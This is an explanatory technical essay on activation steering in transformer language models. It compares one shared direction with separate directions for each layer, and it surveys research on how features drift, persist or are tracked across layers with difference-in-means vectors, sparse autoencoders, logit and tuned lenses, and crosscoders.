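# One shared direction or a separate direction for each layer: steering and editing a transformer at several depths

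## What does it mean to steer several layers with one direction or with many?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without changing its weights. As the model processes text, its intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. To make the model refuse more often or write in bullet points, one can add a fixed vector to those activations, or remove a component from them, before the computation continues.

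A language model computes in layers, and for some years most people steered at only one of them. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) notes that more recent work has succeeded with several layers or all of them. Steering at several layers means choosing between using the same direction at all of them and using a different one at each. A shared direction is simpler and has far fewer numbers. Separate directions can adapt if the model represents the same concept differently at different depths. It is an open question which generalizes better, meaning which works better beyond the examples that produced it, and few experiments have compared the two directly.

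Steering more layers does not reliably improve results. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) built vectors for three writing habits (analogies, bullet points and sophisticated vocabulary) and compared steering at one layer with steering at all layers, each with its own vector. Adherence, the share of outputs that showed the intended habit, rose from 64.7% to 81.2% on a small Qwen model. It rose only slightly on a Gemma model, from 32.0% to 34.3%, and fell on Mistral from 42.5% to 35.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the all-layer vectors came from a different set of fine-tuned weights than the single-layer ones. Kunda and colleagues call steering at all layers "underexplored" and attribute this to earlier researchers finding that it made the model's representations collapse.

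### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it:

h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the vector that enters layer l at one token position, and f_l is what the layer adds to it. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes the two additions separately, but for most purposes f_l can stand for both.

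The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), to which the name and this way of thinking owe much, describes the stream as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in it unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do remove what earlier layers added.

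A steering vector added at layer 10 is still in the residual stream at layer 20 by default, along with any changes the layers in between made in response to it, so additions at several layers can compound. Because h_5 and h_25 share the same coordinates, the same direction can meaningfully be added at both layers, but it may have different effects. Each layer applies its own linear map to the stream before computing anything else, and the direction that represents a concept may change with depth, which is called feature drift.

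### Concepts as directions

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists it among the field's core hypotheses. A direction here is a unit vector u, and the dot product h·u measures how far an activation h lies along it.

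Under the hypothesis, as Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) put it in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, each basic feature should have a single global direction. "Global" here means that the direction should work for every prompt, not just those near the prompts used to find it. Whether it also works across layers is a separate assumption. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explicitly assumes a direction that keeps its role at every layer between some layer a and some later layer b. The paper also gives a real example, a pair of very similar directions that track which of two names comes first in a sentence. This example shows that such directions can exist, but not how common they are or how many layers they usually span.

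The usual way to find a direction is difference-in-means. One collects prompts or answers that show the behaviour and a contrasting set that do not, records the activations of both at layer l, and subtracts the averages:

d_l = mean of h_l over the positive set − mean of h_l over the negative set

*Selective Steering* (2026) divides d_l by its length to get the unit direction u_l. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that, of all constant vectors, the mean difference moves negative activations onto their positive partners with the smallest average squared error. In tests at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean difference gave the intended answer a higher average probability on all seven behaviours than vectors from principal component analysis or a trained classifier did. For refusal, that probability was 87.5% with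 the mean difference, 79.2% with the classifier, and about 65% with the two versions based on principal components. The proof covers one layer at a time and concerns an average over examples, so a particular prompt may still move the wrong way.

### Adding and removing

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) names two popular ways to use a vector once one has it. Activation addition pushes the stream along the vector v with strength α:

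h becomes h + αv

Directional ablation removes whatever the activation has along the unit direction u:

h becomes h − (h·u)u

In a toy residual stream of width two, take the activation h = (3, 4) and the direction u = (1, 0). Adding u with strength 2 gives (5, 4), and ablating u gives (0, 4). Addition shifts every input by the same amount, while ablation removes whatever component each input has along u, so the amount varies and there is no strength to tune. In the terms of *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), addition tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation gives evidence on whether the direction is necessary for that behaviour.

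Strengths are hard to compare between papers because some researchers multiply the raw difference d_l and others multiply the unit direction. A strength of 1 can therefore mean a large or tiny push.

### The options, from least to most freedom

The table is for a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096, which is typical of models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each direction counts as 4,096 numbers and each strength as one.

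| Option | What goes in at layer l | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One layer only | αu at one chosen layer, nothing elsewhere | 4,097 |
| One direction, one strength | αu | 4,097 |
| One direction, a strength per layer | α_l u | 4,128 |
| A shared basis of k directions | a mix of b_1 … b_k, with weights that depend on l | 4,128 × k (16,512 for k = 4) |
| Separately estimated directions | α_l u_l | 131,104 |
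| Jointly trained vectors | v_l, all fitted together | 131,072 |

Adding the same direction at every layer takes no more parameters than adding it at one. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) recalls an early test that trained a single vector to make GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence exactly. When the vector was injected only at the first token position, it scored 99.8 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap at layer 6 alone and 91.7 at every layer. When it was injected at every position, both versions scored 100. Repeating the vector across layers therefore did not improve the score in this test, though reproducing a memorized sentence involves no generalization.

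Letting the strength vary by layer adds only 31 numbers, and there is a practical reason to do it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the length of the stream vector varies considerably with depth, so a fixed push may be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length, which varies the push from layer to layer without any extra numbers to fit. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), on a speech model of width 4,096, also shrinks the push with depth, from 30% of a layer's typical activation length at the first layer to zero at layer 31. (That study uses a different direction at each layer, but the rule doesn't depend on that choice.) Full ablation has no strengths to set, so in that case this option is the same as the previous one.

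The shared basis is a compromise in which each layer gets its own direction, but every direction is a weighted sum of the same k vectors. With k = 1, this reduces to one direction with a strength per layer, and with k = 32 it can reproduce any set of 32 separate directions. The method seems to be nearly untried. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* comes closest. It steers refusal with k directions at once, but finds a new set of k for each layer.

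When people steer many layers, they usually estimate a separate direction for each one. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) describes the plain version, with one unit difference-in-means direction per layer and a single strength for all layers, chosen by grid search. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) lets the strength, as well as the direction, differ between the chosen layers of a 32-layer model.

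Joint training also gives each layer its own vector, but it adjusts all the vectors together by gradient descent instead of computing each one from averages at its own layer. Each vector's training therefore depends on the vectors at the other layers. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained one vector per controlled layer to imitate a copy of the model that reinforcement learning had improved. On most tasks, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the improvement.

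The last two rows of the table have almost the same count, but they aren't equally prone to overfitting. Difference-in-means uses no training loss. It takes 32 separate averages, and only the strengths are tuned. Joint training fits all 131,072 numbers to a single objective. Still, even one layer has enough numbers to fit noise. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of single layers. The classifiers separated the training examples perfectly in every setting, because the activations had more dimensions than there were examples. On new examples from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same classifiers were only modestly better than chance.

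### A borrowed direction and a pooled one

A single direction for all layers can be borrowed from one layer or pooled from all of them. To borrow one, someone computes d_l at every layer, picks the layer that works best, and uses its direction everywhere. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) refers to this kind when it describes a global direction in the residual stream that may be determined by the activations at one particular layer. A pooled direction comes from averaging the 32 directions or from training one vector while it acts at all layers.

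The average of the difference vectors d_l is a natural choice because it minimizes Im and Li's squared-error objective, summed over all layers, when every layer must use the same vector. Layers with long difference vectors dominate this average unless one scales each vector to unit length first.

Suppose a concept's direction at layer 10 makes an angle of 60 degrees with its direction at layer 20. Using the layer 10 direction at both layers gives a perfect match at layer 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 at layer 20. The average of the two directions has a similarity of 0.87 with each. The better choice depends on where in the network the steering has its effect.

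The distinction between borrowed and pooled directions also affects what we can conclude from an experiment. If a borrowed direction beats separate ones, sharing may have helped, or the chosen layer may have had the cleanest estimate while the other layers' own directions were poor. A pooled direction doesn't have the advantage of coming from the best layer, but it may do better than separate directions because averaging partly cancels errors peculiar to single layers. So if one kind of shared direction beats separate ones, that is only weak evidence that the other kind would too.

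### What it means for steering to generalize

The weakest test of generalization is whether a vector works on held-out prompts, which are new examples from the same source as those that produced it. A stricter test is whether it still works when the prompts shift, for instance to a different system message. The strictest of the three is whether it transfers to another task, such as when a vector extracted from short questions and answers has to shape a summary. A vector that produces the behaviour but also garbles the text or lowers accuracy has generalized only in a weak sense, and a fair comparison should measure such damage at equal strength. Using the same α does not ensure equal strength, since the same α at 32 layers is a far bigger intervention than at one. Matching on the size of the intended effect seems safer.

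Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between whether steering works at all in a given model and setting, which they call efficacy generalization, and whether a vector from one setting is useful in another, which they call transfer generalization. Their vectors were meant to make models mention in their written reasoning when the prompt contained a hint. Steering at one layer did this reliably in only one of three models, Gemma-3 12B, where the rate of mentions rose by 26 percentage points on one dataset and by 6 on another. But in that model, a vector from one dataset worked about as well on another dataset as that dataset's own vector. Accuracy fell by at most 7 points, and the share of broken or repetitive answers grew by 2 or 3 points on average.

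### Even one layer is unreliable

Tan and colleagues' study is still the most thorough on single-layer steering. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one trait or behaviour, and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each dataset, they computed a difference-in-means vector at a fixed layer, 13 for Llama and 21 for Qwen, and added it with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that shows the behaviour by taking the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores behind the model's probabilities. They then fitted a straight line to this difference against the multiplier and called its slope steerability.

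On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the average slope was often positive, but individual prompts varied widely. For several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts. Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. For example, some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "A" or "Yes", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data to prevent this. When they changed the system or user prompt, vectors that had worked before mostly still worked, though the effect was weaker on average. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a limitation because people mostly steer to get behaviour the model does not already show.

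These results all come from multiple-choice tests on models that are now old. Results for free text from somewhat newer models look no better. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 writing-style traits on two open models, tuning the layer and strength for each trait. Steering worked well for formal tone and bullet points but badly for rhyme and screenplay format. When the same vectors were applied to summaries and emails, many traits changed in strength, usually for the worse, though tweet style became stronger. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that three other techniques, DoLa, function vectors and task vectors, were brittle across models and tasks.

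Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when the activation differences in the training pairs point in similar directions. They conclude that steering fails when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour. Braun (2026) also argues, in a master's thesis titled *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that one straight direction is often too simple to capture what the model represents. If that is right, neither a shared direction nor separate ones can fix some failures, because no single layer has a good direction.

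Other failures may come from steering at the wrong layer. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was very consistent across datasets. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports instead that the effective region depends heavily on the concept, so testing at one fixed layer can make steering look worse than it is. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer also varies from input to input. These findings may differ because the studies covered different ranges of concepts. To the extent that the later papers are right, steering at every layer is attractive because nobody has to pick one, a reason *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* gives for doing it. With a borrowed direction, however, someone still has to choose which layer to borrow it from.

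## Does a feature keep its direction from layer to layer?

A direction taken from layer 12 is useful at layer 25 only if it still represents the same feature there. The transformer architecture gives reasons both to expect this and to doubt it, and measurements on real models are also mixed. Directions usually change little between neighbouring layers, especially late in the model, but small changes accumulate, and occasionally a single layer turns a direction sharply.

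### Why directions persist and why they drift

The case for persistence rests on the skip connection, the part of h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l) that copies h_l forward unchanged. Difference-in-means vectors obey the same rule:

d_{l+1} = d_l + g_l

Here g_l is the layer's average output on the positive examples minus its average on the negative examples. It is the local effect, the part of the difference that layer l adds. The vector d_l is the accumulated effect, the whole difference in the stream when it enters layer l. If the layer's average output is the same on both sets of examples, g_l is zero and the direction does not change. If g_l points along d_l, the difference gets longer but keeps its direction.

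The feature's direction drifts when g_l, the difference that layer l adds, points in a different direction from the difference the layer received. Suppose each layer adds a difference half as long as the one it received, at right angles to everything that came before. Neighbouring layers then have a cosine similarity of 0.89, so the direction looks stable, but the similarity between layers ten apart is only 0.33.

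Layers can be expected to add such things, since they compute something new. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, suggest that early layers mostly represent the token itself and its position, while later layers may represent more complex properties of the surrounding text. Sarcasm, for example, might first appear in the stream as a few telltale words and only later as a property of the whole sentence, and the model need not store both along the same axis.

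Heimersheim and Turner reported in 2023 that the stream's length, or norm, also grows exponentially over the layers, and Lawson and colleagues confirmed the growth on 10 million tokens. This growth weakens the effect of a steering vector of fixed length, though it doesn't by itself change a feature's direction. The equations in *MoRFI* (2026) show that attention and the MLP each take a normalized copy of the stream as input and add their output to the unnormalized original, so a steering vector's effect on them depends on its length relative to the stream's. Normalization usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor that differs between layers, so even a direction that stays fixed in the stream is slightly skewed in the input to each layer's attention and MLP.

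### How large is a large cosine?

Most studies of drift report cosine similarities, which are easy to misjudge in high dimensions. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.036 at a width of 768 (GPT-2 Small) and 0.016 at a width of 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 at the larger width is therefore more than six standard deviations above chance.

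A cosine well above chance is strong evidence that two directions are related, but weak evidence that one can replace the other. If the cosine is 0.1, a push of length 10 along the first direction moves the residual stream by 1 along the second and by 9.95 at right angles to it. Real activations share some common components, so the true chance level tends to be higher than the formula for random directions implies.

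### Directions from contrasting prompts

The simplest way to measure drift is to compute a difference-in-means direction at every layer and compare the directions. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) did this for 17 concepts, including sarcasm, negation and urgency, in 29 base models (models without instruction tuning), using about 250 sentence pairs per concept. Henry divided each model's layers into zones, each built around a layer where the two sets of activations were especially far apart relative to their spread, and compared the direction at the start of each zone with the direction at its end.

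The cosine between a concept's starting and final directions averaged 0.285, and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model. GPT-2 had the lowest average, 0.10, and Qwen2.5-3B the highest, 0.49. At a width of 4,096, a cosine of 0.285 would be 18 standard deviations above chance. But a push of length 10 along the starting direction would move the stream only 2.85 along the final direction, and 9.6 at right angles to it.

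Some of this apparent drift could be sampling noise, so Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models the two halves agreed with an average cosine of 0.970, so noise seems to explain little of the drift in those models. In an eighth, Gemma-2-2B, the cosine was only 0.760. The check used the layers where the concepts were clearest, though, and directions at the start of a zone are probably noisier.

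The figure of 0.285 also depends on where the zones begin and end. Wider zones leave more room for drift, and their cosines were lower. Neighbouring layers were much more alike, with an average cosine of 0.83 between the last layer of a zone and the next layer, excluding zones that ended at the model's last layer. Henry did not measure whether a direction that had settled at the end of a zone survived to the output. Henry also ignored the sign of each cosine, so a completely reversed direction would count as unchanged, even though steering with it would have the opposite effect.

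Averages like these can hide where the change happens. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed directions for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, the direction in the residual stream changed gradually over the early layers, turned sharply at one attention layer (20 of 28 in Qwen, 14 of 32 in Llama), and then stayed stable to the end. The pattern held for all six personas, but the paper shows it in heat maps and gives no average to compare with Henry's.

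They also found that, past the turning point, the local effects of different attention and MLP blocks were largely orthogonal to one another. Orthogonal additions would quickly turn a short vector, but the direction in the stream stayed stable, so the later additions were presumably small compared with the difference that had already accumulated. If so, the stability comes mostly from the skip connection copying an earlier difference forward.

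Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, found a similar pattern for a rhetorical style, explaining things by analogy. The direction, found by contrasting prompts that asked for an analogy with prompts that asked for a literal explanation, changed rapidly from layer to layer at first and then settled. In Gemma-2-9B's last ten layers and Llama-3.1-8B's last six, the cosine between neighbouring layers' directions was above 0.95. The direction could still drift over longer distances. If each of the nine steps across Gemma's last ten layers had a cosine of 0.95 and turned the vector toward a new direction orthogonal to all the earlier vectors, the cosine between the first and last layers' directions would be only about 0.63.

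So a direction shared across the last third of a model is more likely to work than one shared across all of it. For personas in Llama, directions stay stable across more than half the layers.

### Matching features between layers

Difference-in-means only tracks concepts that someone has chosen in advance, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without a predefined list. It learns to express a layer's activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds one direction for each feature. Because people usually train a separate SAE for each layer, feature 500 at layer 10 has no special relation to feature 500 at layer 11, and someone has to work out which features correspond.

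In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired the features of different layers of Gemma 2 2B one to one, choosing the pairing that made the SAE weights as similar as possible overall. They first rescaled the weights to allow for the growth of the residual stream's norm, which improved the matches. A language model then judged whether the written descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. Almost none did before layer 10. For features starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity of meaning declined gradually and remained significant for about five of the model's 26 layers.

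The failure in the early layers may partly come from the SAEs. The average number of active features varied between 59 and 141 in the first five layers, but stayed near 75 for most of the rest of the model. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs whose averages varied less from layer to layer, matched features predicted the next layer's activations better. One-to-one pairing is also a problem when a feature splits into two at the next layer, because it can be matched with only one of them.

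A few months later, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) dropped that restriction. For each feature at a layer, it looked for the most similar decoder direction in the stream entering the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. A close match only in the incoming stream suggests the feature was carried over. A match in the attention or MLP output but not in the incoming stream suggests the layer created the feature, and a match in both suggests the layer processed an existing one. In Gemma 2 2B, features that were active only in the incoming stream became more common from about layer 16, and fewer new features appeared after layer 18. This fits the late stability of persona and analogy directions.

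Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the matches were causal by removing a feature's closest match from the activations and checking whether the feature switched off. It did so much more often than when they removed a random one of the five closest matches, so cosine similarity does identify causal dependence, at least over a single layer. Comparing distant layers directly was difficult, so for longer distances they chained matches between neighbouring layers. They then suppressed a scientific theme in generated text by scaling down matched features at many layers, which worked better than intervening at one layer. However, each layer used its own feature's direction, so the experiment didn't test how well a shared direction would work.

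The step from the first layer to the second is a special case. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "Manhattan", with polysemantic features, which respond to many different tokens. They measured how similar each kind of feature stayed from layer 0 to layer 1 in GPT-2 Small. They reported this as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the similarity of random pairs. Single-token features scored 10.7 and polysemantic features scored 4.0. Both scores are far above chance, but single-token features persist more.

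At layer 0, 86.8% of all features had no counterpart at layer 1 with a cosine of even 0.3. This is compatible with the Z-score of 10.7, because a similarity can be far above the baseline and still be small. The Z-score also covers only single-token features, which made up 331 of the 24,576 features at layer 0. It can't be converted to a cosine with the 1/√d rule. In 768 dimensions, that rule gives a maximum Z-score of about 28, for a cosine of 1, but Cho and colleagues report pairs above 50, so they must have used a narrower baseline.

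After that first step, many more features persist from one layer to the next. From layer 1 to layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, the share of features without a close counterpart dropped to 16.0%. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 82.8% at the first step, 51.9% at the second and under 5% in later layers. A direction from layer 0 therefore looks like a poor candidate for sharing across layers. Cho and colleagues suggest that layer 0 represents the identity of each token before attention has moved information between positions.

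The low figure for Gemma's later layers and the five-layer lifespan that Balagansky and colleagues found in the same model come from different tests, so they need not conflict. Cho and colleagues looked one layer ahead and accepted any counterpart above a modest cosine similarity, while Balagansky and colleagues looked many layers ahead and checked whether the feature's meaning had stayed the same.

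All of these methods compare directions in fixed coordinates, so a feature that every layer rotates in the same predictable way seems to vanish. To get around this, *ReSAE* (2026) fits an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) for a chosen set of layers, which predicts the stream at each chosen layer from the stream at the one before. It then trains each SAE only on what the map fails to predict. Information that the map can recover from the earlier layer counts as carried over, even if its direction has changed. Anthropic's crosscoders also allow for drift, because they let one feature have a different direction at each layer.

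### One autoencoder for every layer

Lawson and colleagues avoided matching features between layers by training a single SAE on all layers. They treated the activations from each layer as separate training examples, so each feature had the same direction at every layer. If the residual stream only preserves information, a feature should switch on at some layer and stay on for the rest of the pass.

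For any one token, a feature tended to be active at a single layer, but across many tokens the same feature was active at many different layers. Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over the layers, using the variance of the layer number. Pooled over 10 million tokens, the variance for a typical feature was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together. For a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the same feature's variance over all tokens.

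This separates two meanings of "persistence". Several layers may use the same direction, or a direction may stay active from layer to layer while the model processes one token. Steering with a shared direction depends more on the first, because the person steering adds the direction again at each layer. In that respect the result is encouraging, but Lawson and colleagues showed only that the same direction helps to reconstruct the activations at each layer where a feature appears. They did not test whether the feature has the same effect at each of those layers.

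The design may also understate how many layers a feature stays active for. The SAE kept only the 32 most active features for each activation, so it could omit a feature that was still in the residual stream once stronger ones joined it. It also forced each feature to have the same direction at all layers, so a feature that changed direction between layers would look like one feature switching off and another switching on.

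The raw activations changed less from layer to layer than the features did. Lawson and colleagues subtracted each layer's average to control for changes in the norm between layers, and found that the whole residual stream vector was fairly similar at neighbouring layers, more so in larger models. This is only weak evidence about any particular steering direction, because the small part of a vector that represents one concept can change while most of the vector stays the same.

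### Reading the stream through the vocabulary

A fourth approach uses the model's own output as a fixed point of reference. At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix U turns the final stream vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to an intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there. Leaving out the final normalization, the two cases are:

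final logits = U h_final

logit lens at layer l = U h_l

The lens gives sensible words if layer 15 already stores its current prediction along the same directions as the last layer. Otherwise, the lens can give nonsense even though layer 15 contains the information.

The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues in 2023, adds a correction before the unembedding. As Lawson and colleagues describe it, the correction for layer l is a learned matrix W_l and a learned vector b_l:

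tuned lens at layer l = U (h_l + W_l h_l + b_l)

Training adjusts W_l and b_l to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. Each layer needs its own translator because each is a different distance from the output. The translator for layer 5 has to account for the changes made by every later layer, while the one for the second-to-last layer has to account for only one layer's changes. If directions never changed and later layers added nothing to the prediction, W_l and b_l could be zero at every layer and the two lenses would agree.

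Because a translator is trained to match the model's final prediction, it can learn to approximate what the later layers will compute as well as to undo drift. The need for a translator therefore shows that intermediate layers don't simply hold the final answer in its final form, but it doesn't show how far any particular concept's direction has rotated.

Both lenses also work best for features tied to particular words. When Cho and colleagues passed GPT-2 Small's feature directions through the unembedding matrix, 89% of single-token features produced the token they respond to, compared with 12% of polysemantic ones. A direction for sycophancy may have no obvious word to produce.

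Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to test whether drift explained why their features were active in so few layers. They passed each layer's activations through its translator before training the shared SAE, expecting features to stay active over more layers. The spread across layers increased slightly for a single token, but over many tokens it fell to about 40% of the total variance. If drift of the kind a tuned lens corrects were the main problem, the translators should have helped much more.

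### Stable directions can have little effect

The skip connection carries a component of the residual stream forward unless some layer removes it, even if no later layer uses it. A cosine near 1 between the difference vectors at layers 20 and 30 may therefore mean only that the layers in between left that component unchanged. You can't tell from the cosine whether steering at layer 30 will change the output, because that depends on how the remaining layers and the unembedding matrix respond.

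Xu tried steering at every layer of seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and recorded which layer worked best in each. In all 14 models, the best layer came before the one where the analogy direction settles, although Xu describes the two as close together. The gap was between 6 and 21 layers in the instruction-tuned models. In Gemma-2-9B, for instance, steering worked best at layer 18, and the direction settled at layer 28.

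In the three Gemma-2 base models, steering failed at every layer even though the analogy direction could be extracted. Base models follow instructions badly, so their low scores prove little on their own. But in the 9-billion-parameter base model, steering also hardly changed the predicted probabilities. The KL divergence was at most 0.018 at any layer, compared with 0.094 at the best layer of the instruction-tuned version.

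Henry tested the value of settled directions by ablation. Removing them just after each zone reduced the final separation between the two sets of sentences more often than removing the directions from the zones' peak layers did, in 341 of 493 cases. However, the settled directions also came from later layers. When Henry compared them with directions from other layers at matched depth, they won in only 263 cases, or 53.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Depth seems to have produced the advantage, and stability added nothing measurable. (The outcome here was separation in the activations, so the test says nothing direct about behaviour.)

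Depth changes the effect of an intervention even for very simple features. Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features at different depths and measured how much the token's logit fell. In Gemma-2-2B, deletions in late layers reduced the logit 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in early layers, but early deletions disrupted the layers that followed more.

A low cosine between the layer 10 and layer 20 directions doesn't rule out a steering effect either. If the layer 10 direction is added at layer 10, later layers may turn it towards the layer 20 direction, much as they do when the concept arises naturally. The mismatch matters when the layer 10 direction is added again at layer 20, because the layers that would have converted it have already run.

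A shared direction is therefore most likely to work where the direction has settled and enough later layers still respond to it. For analogies that range may be narrow, because steering worked best while the direction was still changing. Personas look more promising for a shared direction. Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream at the layers that earlier researchers had found most effective: layer 20 in Qwen for all but one persona, and layer 16 in Llama. Layer 20 is at the turning point in Qwen and layer 16 is two layers past it in Llama, so the direction that works there stays nearly the same through the rest of the model. But when they added each block's own persona vector to its output, the persona strengthened substantially only at the attention layer at the turning point or, for one persona in Qwen, at the attention layer just before it.

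## What do crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders show about features that span layers?

A feature's direction can change between layers, so comparing directions can miss that it is the same feature. Crosscoders instead treat a feature at layer 5 and a feature at layer 15 as the same if they are active on the same tokens, even if their directions differ. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) apply this idea to what the layers compute. In both methods, a feature has one vector for each layer. Steering several layers with these vectors could be a middle option between using one shared direction and using unrelated directions.

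### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at the AI company Anthropic. Where an SAE works on one layer, a crosscoder reads the residual stream at every layer, for one token position, and reconstructs all of those layers from a single list of feature activations f:

f = ReLU(W_enc^1 h_1 + … + W_enc^L h_L + b)

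A crosscoder gives each feature one encoder vector per layer. It takes the dot product of each vector with that layer's residual stream, adds the results and a bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. If three layers contribute 0.5, 1.2 and −0.2 to a feature and the bias is −0.5, its activation is 1.0. This one number stands for the feature at all three layers.

The decoder has a separate matrix for each layer:

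ĥ_l = W_dec^l f + b_l

Column i of W_dec^l is the decoder vector w_{i,l}, which gives feature i's direction at layer l. The equations do not constrain a feature's vectors at layers 3 and 12 to be similar. If a vector's length is near zero, the feature contributes almost nothing at that layer.

Training adjusts all the matrices to minimize

loss = Σ_l ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖w_{i,l}‖

The first term is the reconstruction error summed over layers. The second keeps the features sparse by penalizing each active feature for the lengths of its decoder vectors, so every layer the feature writes to adds separately to the penalty.

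This basic crosscoder is acausal because it needs the last layer's activation to compute the features that reconstruct the first layer. Researchers can use it to study a finished forward pass, but they can't run it during one. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a weakly causal version, in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. It needed three to four times as many features for the same performance.

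Yun and colleagues had earlier fitted one dictionary to the residual stream at all layers. According to Lindsey and colleagues, they were the first to track features across layers without choosing the features in advance. In Yun's method a feature is the same at two layers only if it has the same direction at both, as in the shared SAE that Lawson and colleagues trained later. The methods differ in what they hold fixed across layers:

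| Method | Activation | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | Separate at each layer | Separate at each layer |
| Yun's dictionary, Lawson's shared SAE | Separate at each layer | The same at every layer |
| Crosscoder | One for all layers | Separate at each layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | One for all layers it writes to | Separate at each layer |

Like a crosscoder feature, the difference-in-means direction d_l can differ between layers while the concept stays fixed, because every layer's d_l comes from the same two sets of prompts.

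### Persistence and cross-layer superposition

A feature can span layers just because one layer computes it and the skip connection carries it forward. In a five-layer example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features are present from the start, and the model combines them into a third that is present from the third layer on. Separate SAEs for each layer would learn 13 features in total, because they would learn each feature again at every layer where it is present, whereas an ideal crosscoder would learn only three.

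Several layers can also build a feature together. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In cross-layer superposition, those neurons are in different layers. This can happen because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the MLPs at layers 10 and 11 both respond to something that was already in the stream at layer 10, they act almost like two halves of one wider MLP. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that cross-layer superposition may be natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

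A feature's direction stays fixed if the feature only persists from layer to layer, but it can turn if several layers build the feature jointly, because each can add its part along a different axis. If layer 10 adds (1, 0) and layer 11 adds (0, 1) for the same feature, the two additions are at right angles, and layer 11 turns the accumulated direction by 45 degrees. A steering direction taken after layer 10 would then capture only half of the final feature.

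### What Anthropic found in an 18-layer model

To test whether features span layers, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. They first normalized each layer's activations so that the long vectors of late layers would not dominate. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. It could represent a feature once, while the SAEs had to learn it again at each layer, so it had more features left for other things. This is good evidence that layers share a lot of structure.

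The comparison at equal feature counts favours the crosscoder because each of its features has 18 encoder and 18 decoder vectors. Training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs, each with as many features as the whole crosscoder. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

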